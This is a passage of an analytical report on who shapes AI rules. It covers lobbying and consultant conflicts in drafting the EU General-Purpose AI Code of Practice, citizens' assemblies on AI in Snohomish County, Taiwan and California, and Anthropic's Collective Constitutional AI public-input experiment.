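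Providers may have gained more access as the process went on. In June 2025, Nemitz and Oueslati wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that a few leading US companies had held bilateral meetings and had exclusive access to the latest version of the text. Nemitz had recently retired as a senior Commission adviser, so the claim deserves some weight, although the article offers no supporting documents. MediaLaws also reports that providers were consulted during the long gap before the final text. The US government also applied pressure, and the Commission confirmed receiving a letter against the Code from the US mission to the EU.

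### The consultants

The AI Office contracted the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera, and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, to help run the process. According to insiders, the contractors organised meetings, collected questions, and reviewed or summarised the written comments that the drafters used.

All three had ties to companies that the Code would cover. Microsoft chose Wavestone in 2023 to help French companies adopt its AI assistant, and gave it a partner award in late 2024, when Wavestone was already working on the Code. Accenture, which sells AI services and works closely with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, bought Intellera in April 2024. CEPS's paying corporate members included Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Kroet reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that the two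 campaign groups took the cases of Wavestone and Intellera to the European Ombudsman, who handles complaints about EU institutions. The groups argued that the Commission's tender rules excluded contractors with conflicting interests.

Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the campaigners consulted, said that such ties do not automatically amount to a conflict of interest, and that it would matter what the Commission knew and checked. Wavestone would not describe its tasks, citing its customers' privacy.

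Padova and Thess, writing from industry's side, had raised a very similar concern months earlier. They thought it would be problematic for consultants to screen stakeholders' comments and draw conclusions from them. Anyone who summarizes hundreds of comments has to choose which ones to mention, and participants whose points are left out will never know. There is no evidence that the consultants slanted their summaries, but publishing them next to the original comments would have let anyone check.

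### One risk through four texts

The best evidence of influence would be a change in the text of the Code. The argument over discrimination is a good case to follow because the Code specifies which risks a company must look for before it releases a model.

| Text | Status of large-scale illegal discrimination |
|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | One of six systemic risks that signatories would have to treat as such |
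| Second draft, December 2024 | Still a systemic risk, but the draft adds a weaker list of "additional risks for consideration" |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Moved from the mandatory list to the risks for "potential consideration" |
| Final text, July 2025 | Not one of the four risks every signatory must assess, but an example of other risks to consider |

The first draft listed six risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; manipulation; and discrimination. The final safety chapter kept cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation as mandatory.

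Suppose thousands of employers use one model to sort job applications, and it ranks women slightly lower than equally qualified men. The first draft would have required the provider to treat this kind of harm as a systemic risk, analyse it and set levels of severity for it. The third draft required the provider to look into the harm only if it was reasonably foreseeable to the provider and specific to the model's most powerful capabilities. Van der Geest objected that providers would decide for themselves what was foreseeable. The AI Act has separate rules for hiring tools, but they apply mainly to those who build and use the tools, and lawmakers have since postponed them.

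Google and Microsoft had asked for exactly this change after the second draft, and the next draft included it. Their lobbying papers used identical wording, according to Corporate Europe Observatory, which took this as proof that the two rivals had coordinated. They clearly shared a text, though it may have come from a trade association.

This makes influence likely but does not prove it. In the first draft, the chairs had invited arguments of this kind by asking which criteria should decide whether a risk is systemic. The change also had a reasonable legal basis, because the Act defines a systemic risk as specific to the capabilities of the most powerful models, and a small model can discriminate as much as a large one. A lawyer could have reached the same conclusion without hearing from Google. The case against the change was that the Act's definition includes harm to fundamental rights,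 and one model used by thousands of employers can spread a bias much further than one prejudiced manager can. The chairs had to choose between two defensible readings, and the companies' papers may have changed their minds or only supported a view they already held.

Their own explanation would help to decide between these possibilities, as would comparing everything each group requested with what it got. Corporate Europe Observatory picked a request that succeeded, and the companies surely made others that failed.

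Caroli's comparison of the first two drafts found that the second loosened some requirements and tightened others. It narrowed the cases in which a provider must have outside experts assess a model before release, and stated that such an assessment would not amount to official approval. Providers had feared that it would in practice, though Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, supported mandatory outside testing. The second draft also required companies to review their safety frameworks every six months instead of every year, and to tell the authorities much more about their training data, including how they had acquired the rights to it. Copyright owners had been asking for this disclosure.

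The third draft moved more clearly towards the companies' position. On copyright, it replaced a duty of "due diligence" on datasets from other parties with a duty to make reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information. Google and Microsoft had complained that the stricter wording would require them to prove they had complied with copyright law. Writers replied that the softer wording still required them to prove a company had used their books, which they usually can't do.

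The final Code also dropped performance indicators. In the first draft, the chairs planned to attach measurable indicators to the Code's measures so that the AI Office could see whether a company was meeting them, and the second draft included many. The Commission accepted their removal because the field was young and companies differ in size, and it encouraged participants to develop indicators later. Those reasons are plausible, but the lack of indicators also makes it harder for an outsider to show that a company has fallen short.

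The final text also has fewer commitments: 12, down from 18 in the third draft. EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, counts 40 measures, which are more detailed than the commitments. The drafters may have reduced the number of commitments largely by merging ones that overlapped, so they did not necessarily drop a third of what companies had to do.

### Signing and refusing to sign

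By September 2026, 21 companies had signed the whole Code, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They include Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and small European developers. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and must show in other ways that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. Meta and the Chinese developer DeepSeek did not sign.

Meta's behavior fits poorly with the idea that companies accept rules they helped to write. Meta was on the list for the provider workshops, which gave it some of the best access. Yet it announced in February 2025, months before the final text, that it would not sign the Code. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that when the Code was finished, Meta's global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said "over-reach" would slow the development of advanced models in Europe.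 Google had similar complaints but signed.

Most of the leading companies signed, which supports the case for negotiation, but it is hard to say how much the negotiation influenced their decision. Signing also makes it easier for a company to show that it complies with the law, and the Commission promised signatories less paperwork and more predictable enforcement. Even a company dissatisfied with the negotiation would therefore have had reason to sign. Comparing companies that took part in the negotiation with similar ones that did not would be more informative.

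Signing the Code also doesn't guarantee compliance. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that in July 2026, days before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers, OpenAI published an account of how its safety, security and transparency work matches the Code. This is OpenAI's assessment of itself, and the approach of enforcement may have prompted it more than any sense of having co-written the rules. OpenAI and Anthropic both had places in the workshops and signed the Code, but the Commission still needs to check on them. It recently questioned both companies about safety incidents, though its questions do not prove a breach.

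The desire for signatures also affected the bargaining. Nemitz and Oueslati argued that some people in the EU had come to judge the Code's success by whether the big US companies signed it, which let those companies weaken it by threatening not to sign. A civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the drafters wanted to give providers enough to get them to sign. Reporters Without Borders had no comparable threat, and the drafting continued after it left.

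The Commission had better alternatives than this suggests. If there had been no adequate code by August 2025, it could have imposed common rules on every provider. It could also have given the finished Code general validity even if no company signed it. Nemitz and Oueslati urged it not to underuse this bargaining power. The Digital Omnibus has since removed the power to give a code general validity, so a company's threat to leave may be more effective in a future round than it was in 2025, unless companies believe that the Commission would really write the rules itself.

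Chatham House, a London policy institute, judged the process more kindly, calling it transparent and inclusive and suggesting that other governments could learn from it. It also recommended that the AI Office work with the drafters on a public report about the process, covering which meetings should be open and how to handle lobbying by very powerful companies. Such a report could explain changes like the one on discrimination, which the Commission's formal assessment of August 2025 did not explain. The assessment found that the Code took due account of affected people's needs, but it based this finding on the content of the measures and, as MediaLaws complains, largely left out how people had taken part.

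### After publication

Arguments over the Code's meaning continued after its publication, because phrases like "reasonable efforts" need interpretation. A new body chaired by the AI Office, the Signatory Taskforce, now discusses how to apply the Code. Only companies that have signed the Code may join, and most of them have, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce*. Bertuzzi reported in *AI model developers see EU launch task force* (2026) that the Taskforce first met on 30 January 2026, that its members include OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, and that it coordinates on guidance, technical developments and research.

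A group like the Signatory Taskforce makes practical sense because, when two companies read the same measure differently, the regulator can sort this out with both of them at once. But these discussions can also settle how strict a rule is in practice. The Taskforce's fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, dealt with safety and copyright, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. No writers' association can be a member, although writers have as much at stake in the copyright chapter as the companies do. Outsiders could read and object to each version of the text during drafting, but they have fewer chances to object to an interpretation that companies and officials reach in a meeting.

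The AI Office plans to review the Code at least every two years and to share any update with the signatories for their consideration, according to the European Commission. The chairs had recommended that the reviews include input from stakeholders more generally.

The AI Act's Advisory Forum is the more balanced body. It first met on 19 June 2026, almost a year after the Code came out. Its members elected two co-chairs in November, Laura Lázaro Cabrera for the non-commercial side and Catarina Santos Nunes for the commercial side, who will lead it together for two years, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. Civil society never had such equal standing in drafting the Code.

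The Forum can only advise, though, and so far the AI Office has largely set its agenda. At the November meeting, the Office presented topics on which it wanted advice, and members split into groups to discuss either AI companions or AI agents. The first review of the Code, due by summer 2027, would be a good test of the Forum. The AI Office could ask the Forum for comments on proposed changes and publish a reply to each comment. If the Office instead works out the changes with the Taskforce and shows them to the Forum afterwards, non-commercial members will be in much the same position as in March 2025.

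Negotiation can be much more closed than this. In September 2026, King Charles III invited leading figures in AI to Dumfries House in Scotland, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, then ran confidential discussions among them. These produced the ten Dumfries House Principles, published on 4 December, according to the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026). The contributors included people from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon, as well as from government, academia, civil society and philanthropy. They agreed that AI must be "safe, honest and transparent by design" and that humans must always control it, as ABC News reported in *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026). Confidentiality probably made it easier for rivals to agree, and it does little harm while the principles are this general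 and bind nobody. It would be a serious problem for a text like the Code, where people could see that discrimination had been dropped from the mandatory list, and protest, because the chairs published their drafts.

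## The case for randomly selected citizens

Everyone who joined the working groups on the EU's Code had applied to take part, and many of them represented an organisation. A nurse who uses a chatbot at work but has never heard of the AI Office would not have applied. Supporters of citizens' assemblies would instead write to thousands of people like that nurse, draw lots among those who accept, and ask those selected what the rules should be after they have heard the evidence. Political theorists call selection by lot sortition. *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) made an early case for using it to govern AI. Hélène Landemore is a political theorist at Yale, and Audrey Tang was Taiwan's first digital minister.

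People with no product to defend ask different questions. Al Hleileh, who runs the company Civic Marketplace, noticed this when he spoke to an assembly on AI in Snohomish County, Washington State. *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*, an article from Mehr Demokratie, a German group that campaigns for direct democracy, gives his account. People in government technology usually ask him about procurement timelines and how to choose a vendor. The assembly's members asked what happens to their data if another company buys the vendor, and whether they would ever know that an algorithm had influenced a decision about a permit.

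Polls also reach people with nothing to defend, but they provide "only broad indicators" of how the public might judge a proposal, Frazier (2026) writes in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*. Pollsters routinely break down their results by region and sex, so it seems unfair to complain, as an article in the Miami Herald does, that a standard survey flattens the differences between groups into an average. The better complaint is that polls record snap opinions. Hillary Moralez joined the Snohomish assembly hoping to stop the county from using AI at all, and Dhruv Raithatha, a software engineer by background, joined to help it get the most out of the technology. Both said that the sessions had broadened their views, as Sanford (2026) reported in *Citizens work together to come up with their county’s AI policies*, though people who have spent three weekends on something rarely tell a reporter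 that it was a waste of time.

At best, an assembly shows what the public would think if everyone had spent three weekends on the subject. Organisers could test this indirectly by running two assemblies on the same question and comparing the results. Tang claims that groups of 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 tend to agree on the same thing. If two assemblies of 40 people reached opposite conclusions, it would be hard to argue that either represented the public.

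Supporters of citizens' assemblies usually argue that experts can say what is possible, while the public can deliberate on what is desirable. Claudia Chwalisz of DemocracyNext, which promotes assemblies, made this argument in a talk summarised in DemNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance*. *What an AI Citizens Assembly Should and Should Not Decide* likewise describes assemblies as very well suited to deciding how much risk a society is prepared to bear, a question that the AI Act and the Code leave to each company.

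### From the invitation to the official reply

Snohomish County, north of Seattle, held its assembly in May and June 2026. Local reporters had found that officials in Everett, the county's largest city, were using ChatGPT for many tasks, and the county council wanted advice on how its own administration should use AI. Civic Genius, a programme of the nonprofit National Civic League, ran the assembly.

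The organisers first sent 15,000 letters to people on the voter roll and in tax records. They delivered about 250 more by hand to social service organisations and care providers, to reach people without a permanent address. They then selected residents at random while matching the county's mix of ages, genders, backgrounds and places of residence. This is a stratified lottery, in which the organiser decides roughly how many seats each category should get before drawing names.

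Members received $500 each for about 40 hours over three weekends. This is $12.50 an hour, well below Washington's minimum wage of just over $17. Himmelreich's worry that participation favours people with time and money applies here too, although most consultations pay nothing.

In the learning phase, members heard how AI works and questioned specialists with different perspectives. The speakers included AI researchers from the University of Washington, a law professor, and a city councillor who also works for Dell. Eight facilitators then guided discussions in small groups, making sure people stayed on topic and had a chance to speak. The groups wrote a list of shared values and used it to draft more than 50 recommendations.

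The members voted at the last of six meetings. A recommendation needed 80 percent support to go to the council, and 35 passed. The members want humans always to make the final decision. They want the county to disclose when it uses AI to answer emails and to tell residents whenever they are dealing with an AI system. They also asked for legal recourse for people whose data leaks, and for a permanent oversight board of technical experts, residents and county staff.

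The council had agreed in advance to receive the proposals officially and respond to them. It received the final report on 8 July. *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI* (Richmond, 2026) reports that the council also gave the assembly's members public recognition. Jared Mead, a council member, told Sanford that the council probably couldn't adopt everything, but that it would be "a disappointment" to file the proposals away. An advance promise to respond doesn't commit the council to adopting anything, but it is worth having because the council would be embarrassed not to respond.

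Voters did not choose these residents and can't remove them. This objection is weak as long as an assembly only advises, because the council answers to voters for whatever it adopts, but it would be much stronger if the recommendations took effect automatically. A related problem is that assemblies disband. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* urges researchers to focus on enduring publics instead of groups that meet for a limited period. A trade union, for instance, could still complain if a council quietly dropped a promise two years later. The permanent board that the Snohomish members requested would partly fix this problem.

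### The arithmetic of small groups

Forty people is a tiny share of a county with more than 800,000 residents. If a minority makes up 5 percent of the population, a random draw of 40 people has about a 13 percent chance (0.95^40) of including none of its members and a 27 percent chance of including only one. The minority gets two seats on average, and it is about as likely to get four or more, at least double its share, as to get none.

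| Size of a simple random group | Chance of no seat for a 5% minority | Chance of no seat for a 1% minority |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 23% | 75% |
| 40 | 13% | 67% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% |
| 447 | practically zero | 1% |

Quotas can guarantee seats for any group the organiser thinks of. Reserving two of 40 seats for a minority, for example, removes the risk that it gets none. But quotas can't cover every combination of traits. Two sexes, four age bands, five districts and three levels of education make 120 combinations, three times the number of seats. Organisers therefore set a quota for each trait separately, so a panel can have the right number of young people and the right number of rural people but no young rural people.

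A larger group relies less on quotas to be representative, but it costs more. France's Citizens' Convention for Climate had 150 members and cost more than five million euros. In Snohomish, payments to members came to $20,000 at most, although postage, staff and venues would have added to that. Although these sums are large for a county that wants advice on its email policy, they are small for a government writing rules for the world's largest technology companies.

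Few people accept the invitation, and this is a harder problem than size. For Climate Assembly UK in 2020, the organisers sent 30,000 letters and about 1,700 people volunteered, less than 6 percent. People who volunteer are likely to differ from those who don't.

Suppose an organiser invites 10,000 people, half of whom follow politics closely. If 6 percent of that half accept and 2 percent of the others do, the pool will have 300 people who follow politics closely and 100 who don't. A simple random draw of 40 would then give the first group about 30 seats, instead of the 20 that would match its share of those invited. Quotas for age and sex would barely change this. The organiser could ask volunteers how closely they follow politics and reserve 20 seats for each group, and some organisers do set quotas for attitudes, but quotas can't bring in people who would never give up three weekends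 to take part.

Quotas also give volunteers unequal chances. With 20 seats for each group, a volunteer from the keen group in this example has a chance of 20 in 300, or about 7 percent, while the others have 20 in 100, or 20 percent. This difference fairly compensates for the uneven response. But when an organiser has six or seven overlapping quotas, software that fills the seats one at a time may leave a few volunteers with almost no chance, because their mix of traits rarely fits the remaining seats.

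Bailey Flanigan, Paul Gölz and colleagues published a solution in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (*Nature*, 2021). Their algorithm works with whole groups instead of single seats. It finds many possible groups that each meet every quota, and gives each group a probability of being drawn. It sets these probabilities to make the lowest chance of a seat for any volunteer as high as the quotas allow, then does the same for the next lowest, and so on. The organiser can number the groups and draw one in public. On data from ten real assemblies, volunteers' chances were substantially more equal than under the earlier method. The algorithm only chooses among volunteers, so it doesn't solve the problem of people ignoring the invitation letter.

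The group can also become less balanced after the draw. Sanford and Mehr Demokratie count 29 members in Snohomish, but the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* has 40 residents starting work on the weekend of 2 May, and New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* also gives 40. Most likely, 11 people dropped out, more than a quarter of the group. If so, the organisers should say who they were, because losing two young men or two farmers could leave a quota unmet.

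The 80 percent rule is a decent answer to the worry about small numbers. With 29 members voting, a recommendation needed 24 votes. If the whole county would split evenly on a proposal after the same three weekends, a random group of 29 would give it 24 or more votes only about once in 3,700 tries. Real members are volunteers who influence one another, so the real chance is higher, but it is unlikely that the 35 recommendations passed through luck in the draw. However, the rule also let any six members block a recommendation, which favours proposals that few people mind over questions that divided members, such as whether the county may replace employees with AI.

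### Who decides what the members discuss

Organisers can influence an assembly without telling members how to vote. Jillian Youngblood, who directs Civic Genius, said that members "start with a blank page" and write their own recommendations, according to HeraldNet's *Help the county write rules for AI’s robots*. But two council members, Mead and Nate Nehring, suggested the subject. The organisers announced in the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly* that the assembly would consider how the county should use AI "to make services more effective and efficient". That wording presupposes that the county should use AI. Moralez, who had wanted to stop it, told Sanford she now understood that stopping it was "completely not an option".

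Jessica Rhodes, another member, complained that the organisers had been "very dismissive" when people raised AI's effects on the environment. Youngblood replied that organisers have to keep to the assembly's remit, which is a specific question on which the council wants guidance. This is reasonable, because a group that discusses everything for 40 hours will probably recommend nothing useful. Still, the council could have let the members spend their first day changing the question.

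Whoever picks the speakers has a similar power. One of the guests was Erna Solberg, a former prime minister of Norway, who according to Youngblood "happened to be in town". Solberg knows a good deal about European regulation, but that is a haphazard way to choose evidence. It is safer to have people from opposing camps agree on the list of speakers, to publish the list, and to let members call their own witnesses. An outside evaluation also helps, but in Snohomish the evaluator, FIDE North America, was also to advise on the design, so it would be evaluating some of its own work.

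These problems would be worse in an assembly on a technical code, where members depend more on what experts tell them. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* proposes a national council of 100 representative people, serving for two years, to choose among "constitutions", the written principles that an AI model should follow. Members would first train for three months, using materials compiled by experts from government and industry. The council would then select three constitutions from a pool, but would not draft any itself. The training would make members much better informed, but if AI companies help to write both the training materials and the constitutions, members may have little left to decide.

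### What assemblies on AI have dealt with

Taiwan's 2024 assembly led to the clearest official action. Scammers were using deepfakes (realistic fake videos or images) in online advertisements. The government sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers asking what to do, and chose 447 people to mirror the population. They met in groups of ten, and each member had to persuade the other nine before an idea could go forward, Tang recalls. The three measures that survived the final vote would label unsigned advertisements as probable scams, make platforms liable for people's losses, and slow down services that did not comply. According to Tang, more than 85 percent of members were happy with the package and the rest could accept it. Tang also says that it became law two months later and that such scams fell by more than 94 percent in 2025.

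Tang helped run this process and relies on official figures, so the numbers should be treated with some caution. If scams did fall that far, the law and its enforcement probably caused most of the drop. The law passed in two months, which suggests that the government already wanted to act. The assembly may have contributed most by choosing the kind of measure and making it easier for rival parties to support.

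California, by contrast, planned to hold its lottery after a stage open to every resident. Its online programme, Engaged California, opened statewide on 7 May 2026, as the California Governor's Office announced in *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time* (2026). Anyone could create a profile and describe how AI affected their work until the questionnaire closed on 2 July, according to Engaged California's *Impact of AI on work* (2026). The state planned to follow this with online discussions in small groups, which the governor's office said would reflect the state's workforce. ODI, the state agency that runs the programme, explains in *California wants to hear from you on AI* that it would draw these groups by lottery from participants who had expressed interest.

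An activist in Snohomish who got no letter had no obvious way into the draw, whereas one in California could sign up and ask every friend to do the same. democracy.community's *You Can Enroll Now in Engaged California* asked people with networks in the state to pass on the link. This is fine for collecting ideas. But if a union and a software company had each signed up a thousand of their people, a lottery among the participants would have overrepresented both groups, and quotas by occupation would have corrected only part of the imbalance.

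The state published its report on 13 October. The ideas with the most support were to hold AI companies accountable for harm, protect people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and set rules for where and how AI can be used safely, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026). The governor's side says the recommendations will help guide policy and add to a framework that includes SB 53, the state's frontier AI law. SB 53 took effect in January, four months before the questionnaire opened, so the exercise can't have shaped it.

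| Exercise | How people came to take part | Size | Subject | Result and official response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan, 2024 | Random text messages, then selection to mirror the population | 447 | Deepfake scam advertisements | Three measures, which became law |
| Snohomish County, 2026 | Letters, then a stratified lottery | 40 or 29 | The county's own use of AI | 35 recommendations, which the council promised to answer |
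| Engaged California, 2026 | Open sign-up, then a lottery among participants | Not announced with the report | AI's effects on work and the economy | A report with three main themes, to help guide policy |

None of these exercises was meant to produce rules for general-purpose models. Snohomish's covered a local government's use of AI, and Taiwan's covered advertisements and the platforms that carry them. California's came closest, because some participants asked for rules on the companies themselves. One suggested testing models for bias before their release, and another wanted to make companies "open up their black box".

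A county can decide how its own staff use a chatbot, but not how OpenAI tests one. Still, Chwalisz and Stefaan Verhulst, a researcher on data governance, have found that local governments often succeed on AI where global efforts stall, and more than 150 examples are on record. That seems right for most uses of AI. But local action doesn't help with the danger that a model gives someone instructions for a weapon, since that danger is the same in every county.

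Larger assemblies have worked on related subjects. Canada's Citizens' Assemblies on Democratic Expression recommended a regulator for digital services and more transparency about automated decisions, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, which argues for lottery-chosen juries to oversee very advanced AI, notes that the EU has held ten European Citizens' Panels with about 2,000 randomly selected people in total. These panels show that the EU can bring together residents of many countries who speak different languages. The Commission could convene another before it reviews the Code in 2027, and ask it how small the chance of a catastrophe should be before a company may release a model.

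### A witness for the AI race

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) propose a global citizens' assembly to help slow the development of the most powerful models. The assembly would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of AI companies and national governments. Patel and Wilson (2025) had suggested something similar in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* They noted that a global assembly was already being set up for climate policy.

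An unusual agreement among rivals prompted Landemore and Tang to write. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in AI and promised independent evaluators the same kind of access to its systems that employees have. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours and made the same promise. Landemore and Tang doubt that this is enough, because American companies are racing each other while the United States races China. Companies and officials in the US use the fear that China would win as their main argument against binding rules, which gives the companies an excuse to keep racing each other.

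Landemore and Tang compare both races to a "stag hunt", a game named after a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can bring down a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Any of them can leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, but then the stag escapes. Nobody prefers the hare, so a hunter leaves only if he stops trusting the others to stay. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each player does better by defecting whatever the others do. The stag stands for AI development slow enough to be made safe, and the hare for the lead that one company or country can gain by racing ahead.

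Some invented scores show why this matters. Let the numbers stand for how good each outcome is for the United States:

| | China slows down | China races |
|---|---|---|
| The US slows down | 4 | 0 |
| The US races | 3 | 2 |

If the US thinks China will slow down with probability *p*, slowing down is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which equals *p* + 2. Slowing down is therefore better when *p* is more than two-thirds. Each country only needs enough confidence that the other will slow down, and doesn't have to be generous or fear punishment.

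Landemore and Tang think this confidence requires verification and a witness that every side finds credible. The evaluators can do some of the verifying, but the companies engage them and define the risk thresholds they use, so their word can't reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. Anthropic has since given six METR staff the promised access, according to the company's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions, and officials in Beijing would surely wonder what had been removed. The global assembly is meant to be the witness that neither the companies nor the governments control.

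The first weak point is the scoring. If racing alone is worth 5 to the US instead of 3, racing becomes the better choice at every value of *p*, even with a perfect witness. Landemore and Tang assume that a lead would be temporary and that the race might ruin the winner too. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, also hold that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both states. A government that expects the first country with much stronger AI to gain lasting military dominance would disagree. Changing who watches can't settle this dispute, because it is mostly about what AI will be able to do.

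Even if the stag hunt is the right model, someone has to find out whether a laboratory in either country is secretly training a larger AI model. Martin and Kelly argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that limits on development can be verified and independently audited, but inspectors would have to do that work. Members of an assembly would read the inspectors' reports, and a government that distrusts the reports has little reason to trust people who have only read them. An assembly could do more good earlier, by choosing the inspectors and setting the thresholds that the companies now set for themselves. The plan also needs access to laboratories in China, and the companies that promised access in September are American.

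It is also doubtful that both governments would find the assembly credible. If seats followed population, an assembly of 1,000 would have about 170 members from China and about 40 from the United States. Washington might well suspect that the Chinese members could not speak freely, and Beijing might be just as suspicious of whoever ran and paid for the assembly. Tang has also acknowledged that selecting 10,000 people from the whole world leaves almost everyone else uninvited, and proposes adding other ways for people to take part at every level.

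Even a trusted citizens' assembly could only report what it found. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, agrees that restraint is rational only if each side has enough confidence that the other is constrained too, but asks for shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, which an assembly cannot provide. Landemore acknowledged this limit a month before the proposal with Tang. *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* outlined a global constitution for AI that no court could enforce, and compared it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which many signatories violate daily. States that refused to join would damage their reputations and might lose access to joint safety research and to supplies of chips. That could work on a middle-sized country, but it is hard to see who would cut off the United States, which has so much control over the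 supply of advanced chips.

The US government took a different approach within a week of the proposal. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of the largest US AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. According to *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026), it leaves audits to the companies' own boards, and no public authority receives reports or can impose penalties. A global assembly could still help define what slowing down means and make it more embarrassing to refuse. But restraint would require the two governments to accept inspections and agree on penalties, which they could do without an assembly.

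Time is also short. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, observe that most institutions, including governments, can't keep up with AI. In August, Landemore described a process with three stages. The first would use the chatbots of companies such as OpenAI, Google and Meta to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should never be allowed to do, and could produce a draft within months. The second would be a live online discussion among people around the world, facilitated by AI systems. The third and slowest would be national and local assemblies leading up to a global one, and Landemore warned that there might not be enough time for them.

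## The case for developers asking the public directly

The first stage of Landemore's plan would run on the chatbots of companies such as OpenAI and Google, and those companies could start asking the public now. A developer decides how its model answers a question about abortion, an illegal drug or a sick child, and can change the answer without waiting for a parliament to act. Supporters of direct input conclude that the public should tell the developer what it wants.

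The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which designs exercises of this kind, argues that public input into model behaviour is crucial because generative AI will shape how people work and communicate on a huge scale. Developers can also act faster than legislators. OpenAI was running pilot studies in early 2025 and announced changes to its rules that August, while the AI Act took more than three years. National borders limit developers less, because a company can survey people in 19 countries and then change a default for users in all of them. Public input can also have a more direct effect, since a sentence that a participant writes can go almost unchanged into the text that trains a model, whereas an assembly's recommendations go to a council that may not act on them.

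In the United States, developers may also have a legal reason to ask the public directly. Frazier (2026) argues in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* that changes have the most effect when made to the documents that set a model's values, but that a law regulating the contents of those documents would face obstacles under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. If courts block such laws, Americans may have few ways to influence these documents unless developers ask them.

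Companies have their own reasons to ask the public. In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025) argue that democratic processes cost a company much less than a forced break-up or a loss of public trust, and can help it decide when its staff disagree. Two of the paper's fourteen authors worked at Meta.

### A thousand Americans write a constitution

Anthropic and CIP ran the best-documented exercise, Collective Constitutional AI, in 2023. Constitutional AI is Anthropic's method of training a model on a constitution, which at that time was a list of principles. Employees had written the constitution for its model, Claude, partly from sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, its account of the experiment, Anthropic acknowledged that this gave developers an "outsized role" in choosing the model's values. It wanted to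 see what members of the public would write instead.

A survey company recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region, but could not balance the sample by race. To qualify, people had to say that they had discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and had read news about it in the past four months. In pilots without this screen, participants had submitted confused, off-topic statements. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) assumed in *Collective Constitutional AI*, their paper on the experiment, that the screen would not bias the sample much, because 58 percent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT. But far fewer people discuss AI with their families than have heard of ChatGPT, so the participants were probably closer to a cross-section of Americans who take an interest in AI.

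The invitation read "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" Participants used Polis, an open-source program in which people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's short statements. They could not discuss the statements. The researchers supplied 21 examples to start with, and each participant had to cast 30 votes before adding a statement. In total, participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each. (Both published accounts give 34 votes per person, which is actually the number of votes per statement.)

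CIP then removed statements that were duplicates, nonsense, hateful, irrelevant or technically impossible, which left 275. It rejected a statement that the AI should report illegal activity because the model had no means of doing so. That reason is weaker now that models can send emails, and whether they should report their users is a serious question. Even if every vote had gone to the 275 remaining statements, they would have averaged only about 139 votes each, so a typical participant never voted on most of the resulting rules.

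Polis sorted participants into two groups by how they voted, with 708 and 386 people in the raw data. The researchers ranked statements by their support in both groups. This removed a statement that put the common good above individual rights and one that put individual liberty above collective welfare. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) sees the exercise as a step towards more democratic AI but warns that it involves a kind of majority rule. The warning is only partly fair, because the larger group could not secure the adoption of a statement that the smaller one firmly rejected. But a minority that made up 2 percent of the sample would be absorbed into one of the two groups and could be outvoted there.

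The researchers took the highest-ranked public statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution, because they knew that the training worked with a constitution of about that length. They then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions that begin "Choose the response that...". For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful."

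One of the merged principles is that the model should avoid racism and sexism. It combines three statements. The researchers had written one of them, "The AI should not say racist or sexist things", as an example to get participants started. They thought it unlikely that their examples had affected the result, and participants did vote for this one. Merging also meant that an idea counted once however many people had suggested it. Anthropic admitted that keeping the duplicates might have reflected majority opinion better, and that it was unsure whether it had made the right choice.

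### From principles to a trained model

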